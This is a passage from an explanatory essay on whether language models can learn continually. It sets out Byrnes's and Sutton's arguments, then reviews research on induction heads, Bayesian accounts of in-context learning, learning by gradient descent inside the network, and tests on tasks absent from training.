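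Byrnes's reason is that training a transformer searches only the things that the transformer can compute with fixed weights, and settles on whatever comes closest. An ideal learner that searched the much larger space of all possible programs would eventually find the deep Q-network's own program, and running that program would reproduce its improvement. To keep improving as the deep Q-network does, the transformer would have to work out how that network's weights would change over millions of updates, each starting from the result of the one before. He accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few steps of weight training, as some researchers have shown. For millions of steps, he thinks the only practical method is to carry them out, which means running a learning algorithm that changes weights.

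This argument has a gap, because the imitator only has to get better at Breakout, and it might do that by a simpler method than reproducing the other network's weights. In a few experiments, imitators have reportedly learned how to learn, though Byrnes disputes the results.

The argument also leaves out RL, which is a large part of how companies now train models. RL can reward a model for learning during a long session, whether or not the model has ever seen anyone do it. When a reader pointed this out, Byrnes conceded that he had been moving between several different claims. He also holds the broader view that no kind of training, including RL, can teach a network with fixed weights to learn continually. He bases this view less on imitation than on the number of layers in a transformer.

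### Linear algebra in the prompt

In Byrnes's best-known thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and let it write unlimited notes. He strongly predicts that the model can't answer hard questions whose answers aren't in the books and then take the subject further.

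He chose linear algebra because its concepts depend on each other. A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers, a vector, into another. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a nonzero vector *v* that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that

*Av* = λ*v* for some number λ.

Someone who has never multiplied a matrix by a vector can't understand the left-hand side. Most textbook sentences are like this because they explain one unfamiliar thing in terms of another.

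Byrnes thinks more reading won't help because each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, even when it draws on earlier tokens. When the model processes a new token, layer 1 starts from the fixed list of numbers for that token. At layer 4, attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens, but only through their layer-4 keys and values, which reflect three layers of work. A result computed at layer 7 of the 12th token therefore can't reach layer 4 of the 72nd. A long textbook gives the network a lot to compute in parallel, but within a forward pass no chain of steps can be longer than the number of layers.

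In Byrnes's view, a chain of new concepts has to fit within that limit. The network must make some sense of matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors, and still have layers left to choose a useful next token. For the following token, it goes through the same layers with the same weights, so it sees the textbooks, as he puts it, "with fresh eyes".

Another researcher replied that the limit applies to a single forward pass and that models get past it by writing. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so after *T* tokens a chain of reasoning can be up to *T* times the number of layers long. For example, a model that can't multiply two large numbers in one pass can write down the partial products, then add them up in later passes without recomputing them. The researcher suggested that concepts could work the same way. After working out an insight about matrices,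 a model could write a clear explanation that early layers can absorb quickly. The cache would then hold a compact representation of the idea for later tokens to use. For those tokens, the researcher argued, a useful cache entry differs little in principle from a changed weight.

Byrnes answered that the model's notes only add text to the textbook, which presumably already explained matrices well. If no textbook could teach eigenvectors to a newcomer in one pass, adding notes won't change that. Notes help a human student because she changes as she writes them. If she could send them back in time to herself before the course, she would still have to do most of the work.

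This answer depends on the premise that no text could let a model new to linear algebra understand enough in one pass to write a useful next token. Multiplication shows that suitable notes can shorten the remaining work. Concepts may be harder to shorten if a reader has to unpack "eigenvector" into matrices and products every time the word appears. On the other hand, a note could give steps for a model to follow line by line: multiply the table by the list, then check whether every entry has grown by the same factor. Byrnes accepts that a model can carry out instructions this way, as a computer does, but denies that this gives it the understanding that produces new ideas.

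His opponent thought RL could train models to write explanations suited to their own early layers, to try several versions, and to notice when one hasn't worked. But he conceded that current models are bad at this, that ordinary text prediction may never produce it, and that RL is an inefficient way to get it. Writing also loses information, because the thousands of numbers in the last layer are reduced to the choice of a single token. Some researchers would feed those numbers straight back into the network, which would avoid the loss but would also change the design that Byrnes is criticising.

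Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the premise remains untested, though several smaller experiments come close. As indirect evidence, Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models have more trouble with large private codebases that resemble nothing on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models learn new concepts from context slowly and badly. Difficult new proofs in mathematics wouldn't settle the question either, because Byrnes expects models to be good at combining concepts they already have.

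None of this shows that updating a language model's weights would be enough. Byrnes would count a system's repeated training on its own output as real continual learning, but he doubts that language models trained this way would come up with useful new concepts.

### Sutton and Javed's big world

Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further and would start over with a different kind of system. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that he and Javed, his former student, left the AI company Keen Technologies to set up Oak Lab. They explain their reasons in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026).

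Those reasons begin with what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents that are just as complex. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting as its surroundings change. A finished model has to be a compromise between all the situations its makers could foresee.

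This leads them to distrust simulators, including good ones. Patel objects that nobody can build a resettable copy of an election. Javed argues that people have to decide what goes into a simulator and notice when it is wrong, so the agent can learn only what its engineers already understand. When the interviewer, Sonya Huang, mentioned self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built and repaired the simulation. He does want agents to practise in simulators, as long as the agents learn the simulators from their own experience and can correct them.

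Huang also asked whether chatbots already learn about her through memory and context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." Taken alone, that reply assumes that learning requires changing the weights, which is the claim in dispute. The big world hypothesis implies that an agent has to keep adjusting, but it could adjust in its context, with general skills in the weights and local details in the prompt, as Huang suggested.

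Javed had a better answer. Some people lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are, and at first they can't walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. The brain rebuilds an ability that had depended on that sense for 20 years. A model can easily learn from a note in its prompt that the taxi limit has risen to 50 euros, but it is much less clear that a note could replace something most of the model's other abilities depend on.

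Javed also isn't satisfied with how Cursor's model learns. Cursor pools data from many users before each update, while he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with everyone else. The obvious way to do this today, updating the whole network on one example at a time, causes catastrophic forgetting.

Sutton calls that problem "totally curable". The proposed cure would give each weight its own step size, which determines how far a new example can move it, and the system would learn the step sizes along with everything else. Most would end up tiny, so a new example would change only the weights it was relevant to. The network would also keep adding units with random weights and keeping the useful ones, an idea from continual backpropagation, an earlier algorithm from Sutton's group. Javed said that developers would have to train a new model from the beginning rather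 than apply these methods to an existing one, because the system has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

In Rich Sutton's view, weight updates are only one component, and a chatbot that had them nightly would still lack most of what intelligence requires beyond language. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), which summarises the design behind his new company, describes an agent that pursues a goal and learns from the results of its actions. It learns a model of its world, plans with it, and keeps creating its own abstractions, with every part learning continually. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton has also argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can imitate but can't evaluate its own output. He puts the skilled use of language at 20 to 25% of intelligence.

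The researchers behind this work acknowledge that it is only a research programme so far. They told Sequoia Capital that no existing system learns a model of the world in terms of its own abstractions and then plans with it. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than current ones at first, and gives this as a reason why the large companies won't pursue them. He may well be right, but then outsiders could learn very little from weak early results about whether the approach works.

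### Results that would count against each argument

Patel's argument is the easiest to test. A company could give a model with fixed weights the job of one of his editors for six months, with a long context and unlimited notes, and compare it each month with a fresh copy that had only the written instructions. Both copies would have to be the same version, so that a new release couldn't explain the difference. If the experienced copy's lead over the fresh one grew about as fast as a human editor improves, Patel would be wrong about what context and notes can do. His point about simulators would fail if agents that had practised only in simulation matched experienced people at running real businesses or lawsuits. Testing that would take many cases, because the results of both depend heavily on luck.

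A single clear success in the linear algebra experiment would refute Byrnes. A failure would be weaker evidence for him, because physics, statistics and computer graphics all use linear algebra, and a model trained without any of that material might be too weak to learn much of anything. Byrnes himself proposed a test of his claim about imitation that would be easier to run. Researchers would train the imitator on a record of the deep Q-network's training that stops while the network still plays badly, then freeze the imitator's weights and see whether it goes on to play better than anything in the record.

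Hardly anyone disputes that the world is bigger than any model of it, so Sutton and Javed's argument is most open to challenge in the conclusions they draw from this. Their case would be seriously weakened if a frozen model coped for years, through context alone, with changes as basic as the loss of proprioception. It would also be seriously weakened if engineers updated an ordinary language model on one person's experience, one example at a time, without damaging what it knew. Patel would welcome that second result, which would remove Javed's main reason for training a new foundation model from scratch.

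## How a fixed network learns from its prompt

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so anything it learns from the prompt must be held in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers have explained this learning as a copying circuit, as a choice among tasks the network already knows, and as a small learning algorithm that runs inside the network. These explanations overlap more than they conflict, but they imply different limits on what a prompt can teach.

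### Induction heads

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, and each head matches queries with keys separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token.

One example is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears and "Mrs" later appears again. If each word is treated as one token, the circuit works in two steps. In an early layer, one head copies a record of the previous token into each token's list of numbers, so the list for "Dursley" records that it came after "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" searches for a token that came after "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and raises the probability of that word. The circuit needs two layers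 because the second head uses the record made by the first. It also makes mistakes. When the passage first mentions Mrs Potter, a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less well than it did before it had them.

Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must make that token more likely as the next prediction. Because the tokens are random, the model can't have memorised them as a phrase.

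To see when in-context learning develops, the researchers measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (a nat is a logarithmic unit of prediction error). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats, which means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared during the same period. Models with a single layer showed neither this rise nor induction heads.

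Two things that develop together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the models directly. They changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the previous token, which lets one layer form an induction head, where normally two are needed. One-layer models then learned in context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. When they removed the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They ran no such experiment on their largest models, and they acknowledged that the same stage of training might produce other mechanisms.

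*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal experiment to somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. So these models also depend heavily on induction heads, though the largest, which is still small by current standards, seems to have another mechanism that partly compensates for their loss.

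An induction head works whatever A and B are, so a prompt can teach an association that appears nowhere in the training text, such as which cost centre a new project belongs to. Literal copying can't do much more than that, but Olsson and colleagues suspect that similar circuits also match tokens that are alike but not identical. If an expenses log lists a taxi in Lyon under travel, such a circuit could put a train to Paris in the same category. But the network learned during training which tokens to treat as alike. On this account, a prompt can make new connections between things the network already represents, but it can do little where the network has no useful representation.

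### Choosing among tasks

Induction heads don't obviously explain how a model identifies its task from a few examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that training documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the rest of a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, which the paper calls its concept. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", the same kind of inference leads the model to predict "Polish".

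In their theory, the model averages over all the concepts it knows and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Each example changes the weights in this sum by Bayes' rule. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with the labels swapped, so that good reviews are labeled "negative". Suppose also that the model, from its training, assigns odds of 1 to 99 to this flipped rule and a one-in-ten chance to any label being a mistake. A swapped label then has a probability of 0.9 under the flipped rule and 0.1 under the ordinary one, so each swapped label multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by nine.

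| Swapped examples so far | Odds for the flipped rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

The odds become better than even at the third example. The model has only switched between two rules it already had, although from outside it looks as if it has learned a new one. A rule that starts at odds of one to a million would still need only seven such examples to become the more likely one. But if the model gives a rule a probability of exactly zero, no number of examples will raise it, because multiplying zero by nine still gives zero.

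Xie and colleagues build this limit into their theory by assuming that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the training data. They prove that, if the concepts are also different enough to tell apart, the model's predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. This holds even though prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography, for example, would rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

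Small transformers trained on artificial documents from five concepts, each a set of probabilities for what follows what, did better when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. When the prompts came from five new concepts, the models failed to learn from them at all.

That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network trained on only five concepts can do well by memorising them, and its training does little to favour anything more general. A large language model also doesn't store an explicit list of concepts and their probabilities. Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might split into parts, such as a subject matter and an operation like copying or reordering, so that a model could handle a pairing it had never seen. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey of explanations, describes later experiments in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor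 and still generalised to kinds of function absent from their training. A zero probability in the calculation is still a hard limit, but nobody can read off which tasks have zero probability in a real model. Only tests on unfamiliar tasks can show how far the model can combine what it has learned.

Real language models aren't very good Bayesians. A Bayesian who expects the next example to raise her estimate should raise it now, so her estimates never drift in a direction she could have predicted. This is called the martingale property, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate it. The order of the examples also shouldn't matter to an ideal learner who takes them to be independent. Yet in Xie and colleagues' artificial data, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, and GPT-3 is sensitive to order as well. The Bayesian account is probably best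 read as a description of what a good in-context learner approximates.

### A learning algorithm in the activations

Bayes' rule gives the answer a network should reach but not how layers of attention could compute it. In late 2022, two groups proposed that a network can run a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt: Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, and von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent, the procedure behind ordinary training, consists of repeated gradient updates.

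The simplest case is a prompt that shows 1→2 and 2→4 and then asks about 3. The hidden rule is *y* = *wx*, and the learner has to find *w*. It starts from *w* = 0 and measures its error as

L(*w*) = ½ Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The gradient of this error is Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. At *w* = 0 it is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 1/5 the new value is *w* = 0 + 10/5 = 2. The prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

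Attention can get the same answer without ever computing *w*. In linear attention, a simplified form without the exponential and the normalisation, each earlier token contributes its value multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. Let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, the values the answers 2 and 4, and the query 3. The sum is

2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 6 + 24 = 30

and multiplying by 1/5 gives 6. The two calculations agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order:

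(η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) · *x* = η Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*)

where η is the step size and *x* the query. On the left, the learner first updates a weight and then applies it. On the right, the layer compares the query with every example and adds up the results.

Von Oswald and colleagues prove this for inputs and answers of any dimension. They average the error over the examples, so in their notation the step size here would be 2/5. If the learner starts from another *w*, the values become the remaining errors *y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ, and each further layer can take another step.

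The step size is fixed in the network's weights, so it can be wrong for some prompts. A step of 1/5 is perfect in this example only because 1² + 2² = 5. If the prompt showed 2→4 and 4→8 instead, the rule would be the same, but the layer would arrive at *w* = 40/5 = 8 and answer 24. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained layer similarly got rapidly worse on inputs larger than those in its training, as did gradient descent with a step size tuned to the training range.

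They had trained this layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples and ten unknown coefficients. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent. After a simple rescaling, they could average its weights with the ones they had derived by hand without losing accuracy. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent and behaved more like a variant that also corrects for the error changing faster in some directions than in others.

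All of this assumed that each example is a single token, but in ordinary text an input and its answer are separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network learned to merge each input with its answer in the first layer and take one gradient step in the second. The first layer works much like the first half of an induction circuit, and they suggest that induction heads may be a special case of learning by gradient descent.

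Akyürek and colleagues tested networks with ordinary attention and up to 16 layers on problems with eight unknown coefficients. A single gradient step was the closest match only for one-layer networks, and even then a poor one. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which fits a line while keeping the coefficients small. Those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the exact best fit.

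When the researchers added noise to the examples, the model's predictions best matched ridge regression with the penalty that Bayes' rule prescribes for that amount of noise. The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are therefore compatible, at least in this case, since one describes the answer and the other describes a way of computing it. Akyürek and colleagues could also read intermediate results from the activations. On a smaller problem, the sum Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, which is 10 in the example above, became readable around layer 7 and the estimated coefficients around layer 12.

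Deep networks may not be using gradient descent to learn from a prompt. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) presents evidence for a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps. It seems safer to conclude that these networks run some learning algorithm than to name a particular one.

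Akyürek concluded from this work that models don't just memorise tasks but "can learn new tasks", as Zewe reported in *Solving a machine-learning mystery* (2023). He is right about regression, because the coefficients in a test problem are new to the network, which has to work them out from the examples. But every problem it is given is still linear, and it learned the procedure for solving linear problems during training.

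Von Oswald and colleagues got a small transformer to fit sine waves by training it on sine waves. The feed-forward part of the network computed useful features of the input, and the attention layer then adjusted how to combine them. In this account, the prompt sets new coefficients on features learned in training. This construction can't handle a prompt that requires a new feature. A deep network might build one in stages, but the regression experiments give no evidence that it would. The number of layers also limits how many steps fit in one forward pass, which is the limit that Byrnes and his critics argue about.

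It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. The regression networks trained only on sets of examples that shared a rule, and very little of the internet looks like that. The exact match with gradient descent needs linear attention, and von Oswald and colleagues found only an approximate match with ordinary attention. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. One gradient step on all the examples also gives the same result in any order, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's sensitivity to order. The results show that a transformer can learn a learning algorithm when its training rewards one, but not that a language model uses one when it reads ten labelled film reviews.

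### The prompt as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for ordinary attention and any prompt, a network with the prompt gives the same output as the network without the prompt but with slightly different weights.

The idea is easy to see with single numbers. Suppose that the attention step outputs 1 for the current token when there is no context and 3 when there is. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight of 2, so with the context it produces 6. It would also produce 6 without the context if its weight were 6 instead of 2. For lists of numbers, the change in the weight matrix *W* is

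Δ*W* = *W*(*a*′ − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

where *a* is the attention output without the context and *a*′ the output with it. Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*(*a*′ − *a*), exactly the difference that the context made. The change is about as simple as a change to a matrix can be, since every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

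The equivalence between reading a prompt and updating the weights isn't enough to refute Sutton's complaint that a chatbot's weights never change. It holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which learns nothing from its prompt. The software also never carries out the equivalent weight update.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes that successive tokens produce as steps of gradient descent. In the paper's 2026 revision, they grant that this form is a matter of algebra, because any series of additions can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error. More importantly, Δ*W* depends on the token the network is currently processing, whereas fine-tuning makes a single change that applies to every token. The same policy document, for example, amounts to one change of weights at the word "taxi" and another at the word "dinner".

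Their better evidence comes from comparing the implicit changes with actual fine-tuning. As they gave a network more regression examples, the implicit changes reduced its error at about the same rate as fine-tuning on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. They also fitted a single fixed change to as many as 100 different queries and found that it approximates the effect of a whole prompt, though only in a one-layer network. Both results again concern linear regression.

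This work doesn't change the ceiling on what a network can learn from its prompt, because the altered weights only reproduce what the forward pass already computes. But it does undermine any argument that rests only on where a network stores a change, since a change in the activations can have the same effect as a change in the weights for the current token. The two still differ in how long they last and whether later learning can build on them.

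### Which training produces the ability, and why it can fade

A new transformer has none of these mechanisms. Training has to produce them, and not all data will do it.

To learn new tasks from its prompt, a network must first be trained on enough different tasks. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, Letey (2025) describes a case that she and her colleagues solved mathematically. They trained a linear-attention model on a fixed number of regression tasks and compared its error on new tasks with its error on the training tasks. With plenty of data and long prompts, the gap between the two errors shrinks steadily as the number of training tasks grows, and vanishes when there are as many tasks as regression coefficients. With ten coefficients and only nine training tasks, new tasks can always differ in some way that the model never had to handle in training. A predictor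 that picks the best-fitting task from its training closes the gap far more slowly. Letey reports a similarly sharp change in a transformer with ordinary attention.

This suggests that Xie and colleagues' model may have failed with new concepts because five concepts were too few. It also supports Gwern's argument that variety leads a network to learn a procedure instead of storing answers. But the new tasks in Letey's model come from the same distribution as the old ones. Nobody knows how many "coefficients" office tasks have, or whether internet text covers them all.

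In-context learning also depends on how the training data is arranged. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers learn in context when many items are rare and when items come in bursts, so that one which appears once is likely to appear again soon. Natural text has both properties. A minor character's surname may occur thirty times in one novel and nowhere else, so a model has little chance to store who he is in its weights, but a reader can usually find out from the previous page. Longer contexts can make induction heads slower to develop. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

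Singh and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer may learn in context for a while and then, with more training on the same kind of data, come to rely on what its weights have stored. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Bryan Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why in-context learning appears and why it fades, using a simple model with one predictor that uses the context, another that uses the weights, and a gate that chooses between them.

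Suppose the context gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however long training lasts. Early in training, the weights are wrong half the time, so the gate makes fewer errors by using the context. Once the network has trained on the same items often enough, the weights may be wrong only 2% of the time, and the gate makes fewer errors by using them. From then on, training does little to preserve the ability to use the context. Any loss of that ability shows up only when someone tests the network on a new item or gives an old item a new label. Chan and colleagues found matching behaviour in a full transformer trained on this kind of data, and elicited both kinds of learning in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

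In-context learning doesn't seem bound to fade in language models. New text keeps introducing names and facts that the weights haven't stored, and in the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the benefit from context stayed at about 0.4 nats until training ended, though they acknowledged that this average could hide changes. The risk is probably greater when a developer trains a model repeatedly on narrow material. If a company fine-tuned its expenses assistant on thousands of questions whose answer was always 40 euros, the assistant might learn to ignore the policy in its prompt and keep answering 40 after the policy changed to 50.

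## Whether learning from the prompt reaches tasks and concepts absent from training

A model given ten labelled film reviews in a prompt might learn from them how to label reviews, or it might already know how and use the examples only to recognise that the user wants reviews labelled. Brown and colleagues left open which of these GPT-3 does. Others are more sceptical, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), who wrote in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* that a model is unlikely to learn a concept from examples in its context window if the concept wasn't in its training data.

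Much of the disagreement arises because "absent from training" can mean several things. A prompt may give a new name to something the model can already recognise, state a new fact, combine familiar operations in a new way, or require a concept for which the weights hold nothing useful. The last case is the hardest, and evidence about the easier ones doesn't settle whether a model can learn such a concept from a prompt.

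### Random and flipped labels

The best-known early evidence that prompts select abilities learned in training came from Sewon Min and colleagues in 2022. They gave models examples with random labels in place of the correct ones, and the models often still classified new texts correctly. The examples apparently showed the models the format and the permitted answers, while the connection between a text and its label came from the weights.

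A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that a good review was always labeled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but large ones tended to follow the flipped labels. Large models could also learn labels unrelated to the task, such as arbitrary words in place of "positive" and "negative".

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Bayesian example given earlier, each swapped label raises the odds of the flipped rule, and an ordinary label would lower them by the same factor. Random labels include about as many swapped labels as ordinary ones, so the odds hardly move and the model keeps its usual rule. Consistently flipped labels all raise the odds of the flipped rule, so the model switches to it. A model that only selects among known rules could therefore produce both results if those rules include "do the opposite". Wei's experiment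 shows that large models use the labels in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they learn a new kind of task.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open models, on patterns of random tokens that the models are very unlikely to have memorised. In one task, each example lists several tokens and then repeats the one in a certain position, and the model has to do the same with a new list. The models could follow such patterns, but they did worse when the tokens were rarer. A procedure for copying the second item in a list should work equally well whatever the items are. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of executing a symbolic algorithm.

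### Functions outside the training mix

Small transformers allow a cleaner test of whether a model is selecting among tasks it learned in training, because researchers can control all the training data. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on several families of mathematical functions, such as straight lines and sine curves. Given some points from a new function in one of these families, the network identified the right family and predicted further points almost as well as a network trained on that family alone. It did badly on functions outside these families, including sums of a line and a sine curve, even though it had trained on lines and sine curves separately.

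In the same year, Allan Raventós and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained transformers on linear regression and varied the number of distinct tasks, each with its own coefficients. With few tasks, the network behaved like a predictor that assumes every prompt comes from one of the training tasks. Above a certain number, it began to solve tasks with coefficients it had never seen, about as well as a method that makes no such assumption. This is hard to explain as selection from a stored list of tasks. Letey's solvable model later explained a similar transition mathematically.

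Small transformers seem able to learn new coefficients from a prompt within a family of functions they were trained on, as in Raventós's study, but not a new family, as in Yadlowsky's. Even within a family used in training, success can depend on whether the prompt resembles the training data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes an experiment in which transformers trained to do least-squares regression failed when the distribution of prompts changed. A network that actually carried out least squares would not have failed in that way. Von Oswald's trained layer had a similar weakness with inputs larger than those in its training.

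The selection view also has theoretical support. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that if training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently pick up one of those tasks from its prompt. They describe this more as identifying the task than as learning it. That conclusion depends largely on their assumption, since the theorem concerns tasks already in the mixture.

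Adding more unusual tasks to the training data may not solve the problem. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find that making unusual tasks relatively common in training makes selection more robust when prompts change but worsens generalisation, especially when data is scarce.

### De Wynter's nine tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (Adrian de Wynter, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled tests on full-sized language models. It uses a standard definition from learning theory, under which a learner has learned a task if its error stays low on new cases, including cases from a different distribution than its examples. In-context learning can meet this definition in principle, so de Wynter measures how well it does in practice.

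He chose nine tasks with answers that a program can check, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one string is another one reversed, or whether a list of moves leads through a maze. He wrote the data with artificial symbols where possible, so the model had to rely on the examples rather than the meanings of words. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each of the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) made 1.89 million predictions. He deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%.

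| Task | Best prompt, average over models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Follow operations on a stack | 73% | 72% |
| Recognise a reversed string | 61% | 72% |
| Compute a vending machine's balance | 16% | not tested |

The conventional methods were decision trees, nearest-neighbour matching and a small neural network. The language models compare poorly with them, but the conventional methods were trained on 2,000 cases, while a prompt held at most 100. Most of these tasks have yes-or-no answers and balanced test sets, so the 61% for reversed strings is not far above guessing.

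Accuracy generally rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful people associate with few-shot prompting. De Wynter also replaced the written instructions with random words. The models did badly at first, but with enough examples they matched or nearly matched their accuracy with proper instructions. So the models were getting a lot of information from the examples, not just recognising a task from its description.

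The models learned something less general than a rule. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can solve a maze or find a pattern, yet the models' best average scores were 63% on the maze task and 94% on the pattern task. Accuracy also fell as the test cases became less like the examples. The drop was by far the steepest with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out steps before answering. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one, because models rely more on statistical regularities in the prompt than on the relations that define the task.

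The averages suggest that "not robust" is somewhat too strong. With most prompts, average accuracy changed by only a point or so as the test cases moved away from the examples. But many of those averages were around 50%, and accuracy can't fall much if the model hasn't learned the task.

The study has two larger limits. First, its four models are all now old, and none is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still be brittle. Second, counting zeros and reversing strings are standard exercises in computer science, so a model may know them from training even when unfamiliar symbols hide the task. Success on them therefore doesn't prove that the examples taught the model anything new.

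### Symbols with no fixed meaning

Nostalgebraist suggested inventing false arithmetics to see whether GPT-3 could learn their rules from examples. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *In-Context Algebra*, on small transformers they trained for the purpose.

Their arithmetic comes from groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The grouping of operations also doesn't matter, so (*xy*)*z* always equals *x*(*yz*). The hours on a clock form a group under addition. For each sequence, the researchers randomly chose groups and randomly assigned letters to their elements, so *a* might stand for three o'clock in one sequence and a reflection of a square in the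 next. The model saw a list of facts such as "*aa* = *b*" and had to complete the next one.

Suppose a group has three elements and the prompt contains

*aa* = *b*, *ac* = *a*

and then asks for *ab*. In a group, combining *a* with different elements always gives different results. The results *b* and *a* are taken, so *ab* must be *c*. The second fact also shows that *c* is the identity, because it leaves *a* unchanged, and it follows that *bc* = *b*. Nothing the model learned about these letters in earlier sequences would help.

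The main model had four layers and was given sequences of up to 200 facts, written with 16 letters. Many questions in sequences this long repeat an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues also tested the model on products that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, even with the two letters swapped. It was still almost always right, and it was nearly perfect on eight-element groups that they had left out of training. By altering the network's activations, they confirmed that it uses the two kinds of inference in the example. It tracks which letters belong to the same group and rules out the answers already taken, and it identifies the identity element.

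The model had only partly learned the associative law, (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*). When the answer required chaining facts together through this law, it scored 60% with 50 facts in the prompt and 57% with 100.

The researchers also tested the model on structures that break the laws of groups. It did well on semigroups, which keep only the chaining law, and worse on quasigroups, which keep the rule about different results but not the chaining law. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which have no laws. The magma result is weak evidence about the model, because no one can deduce a missing product in an arbitrary table from the others.

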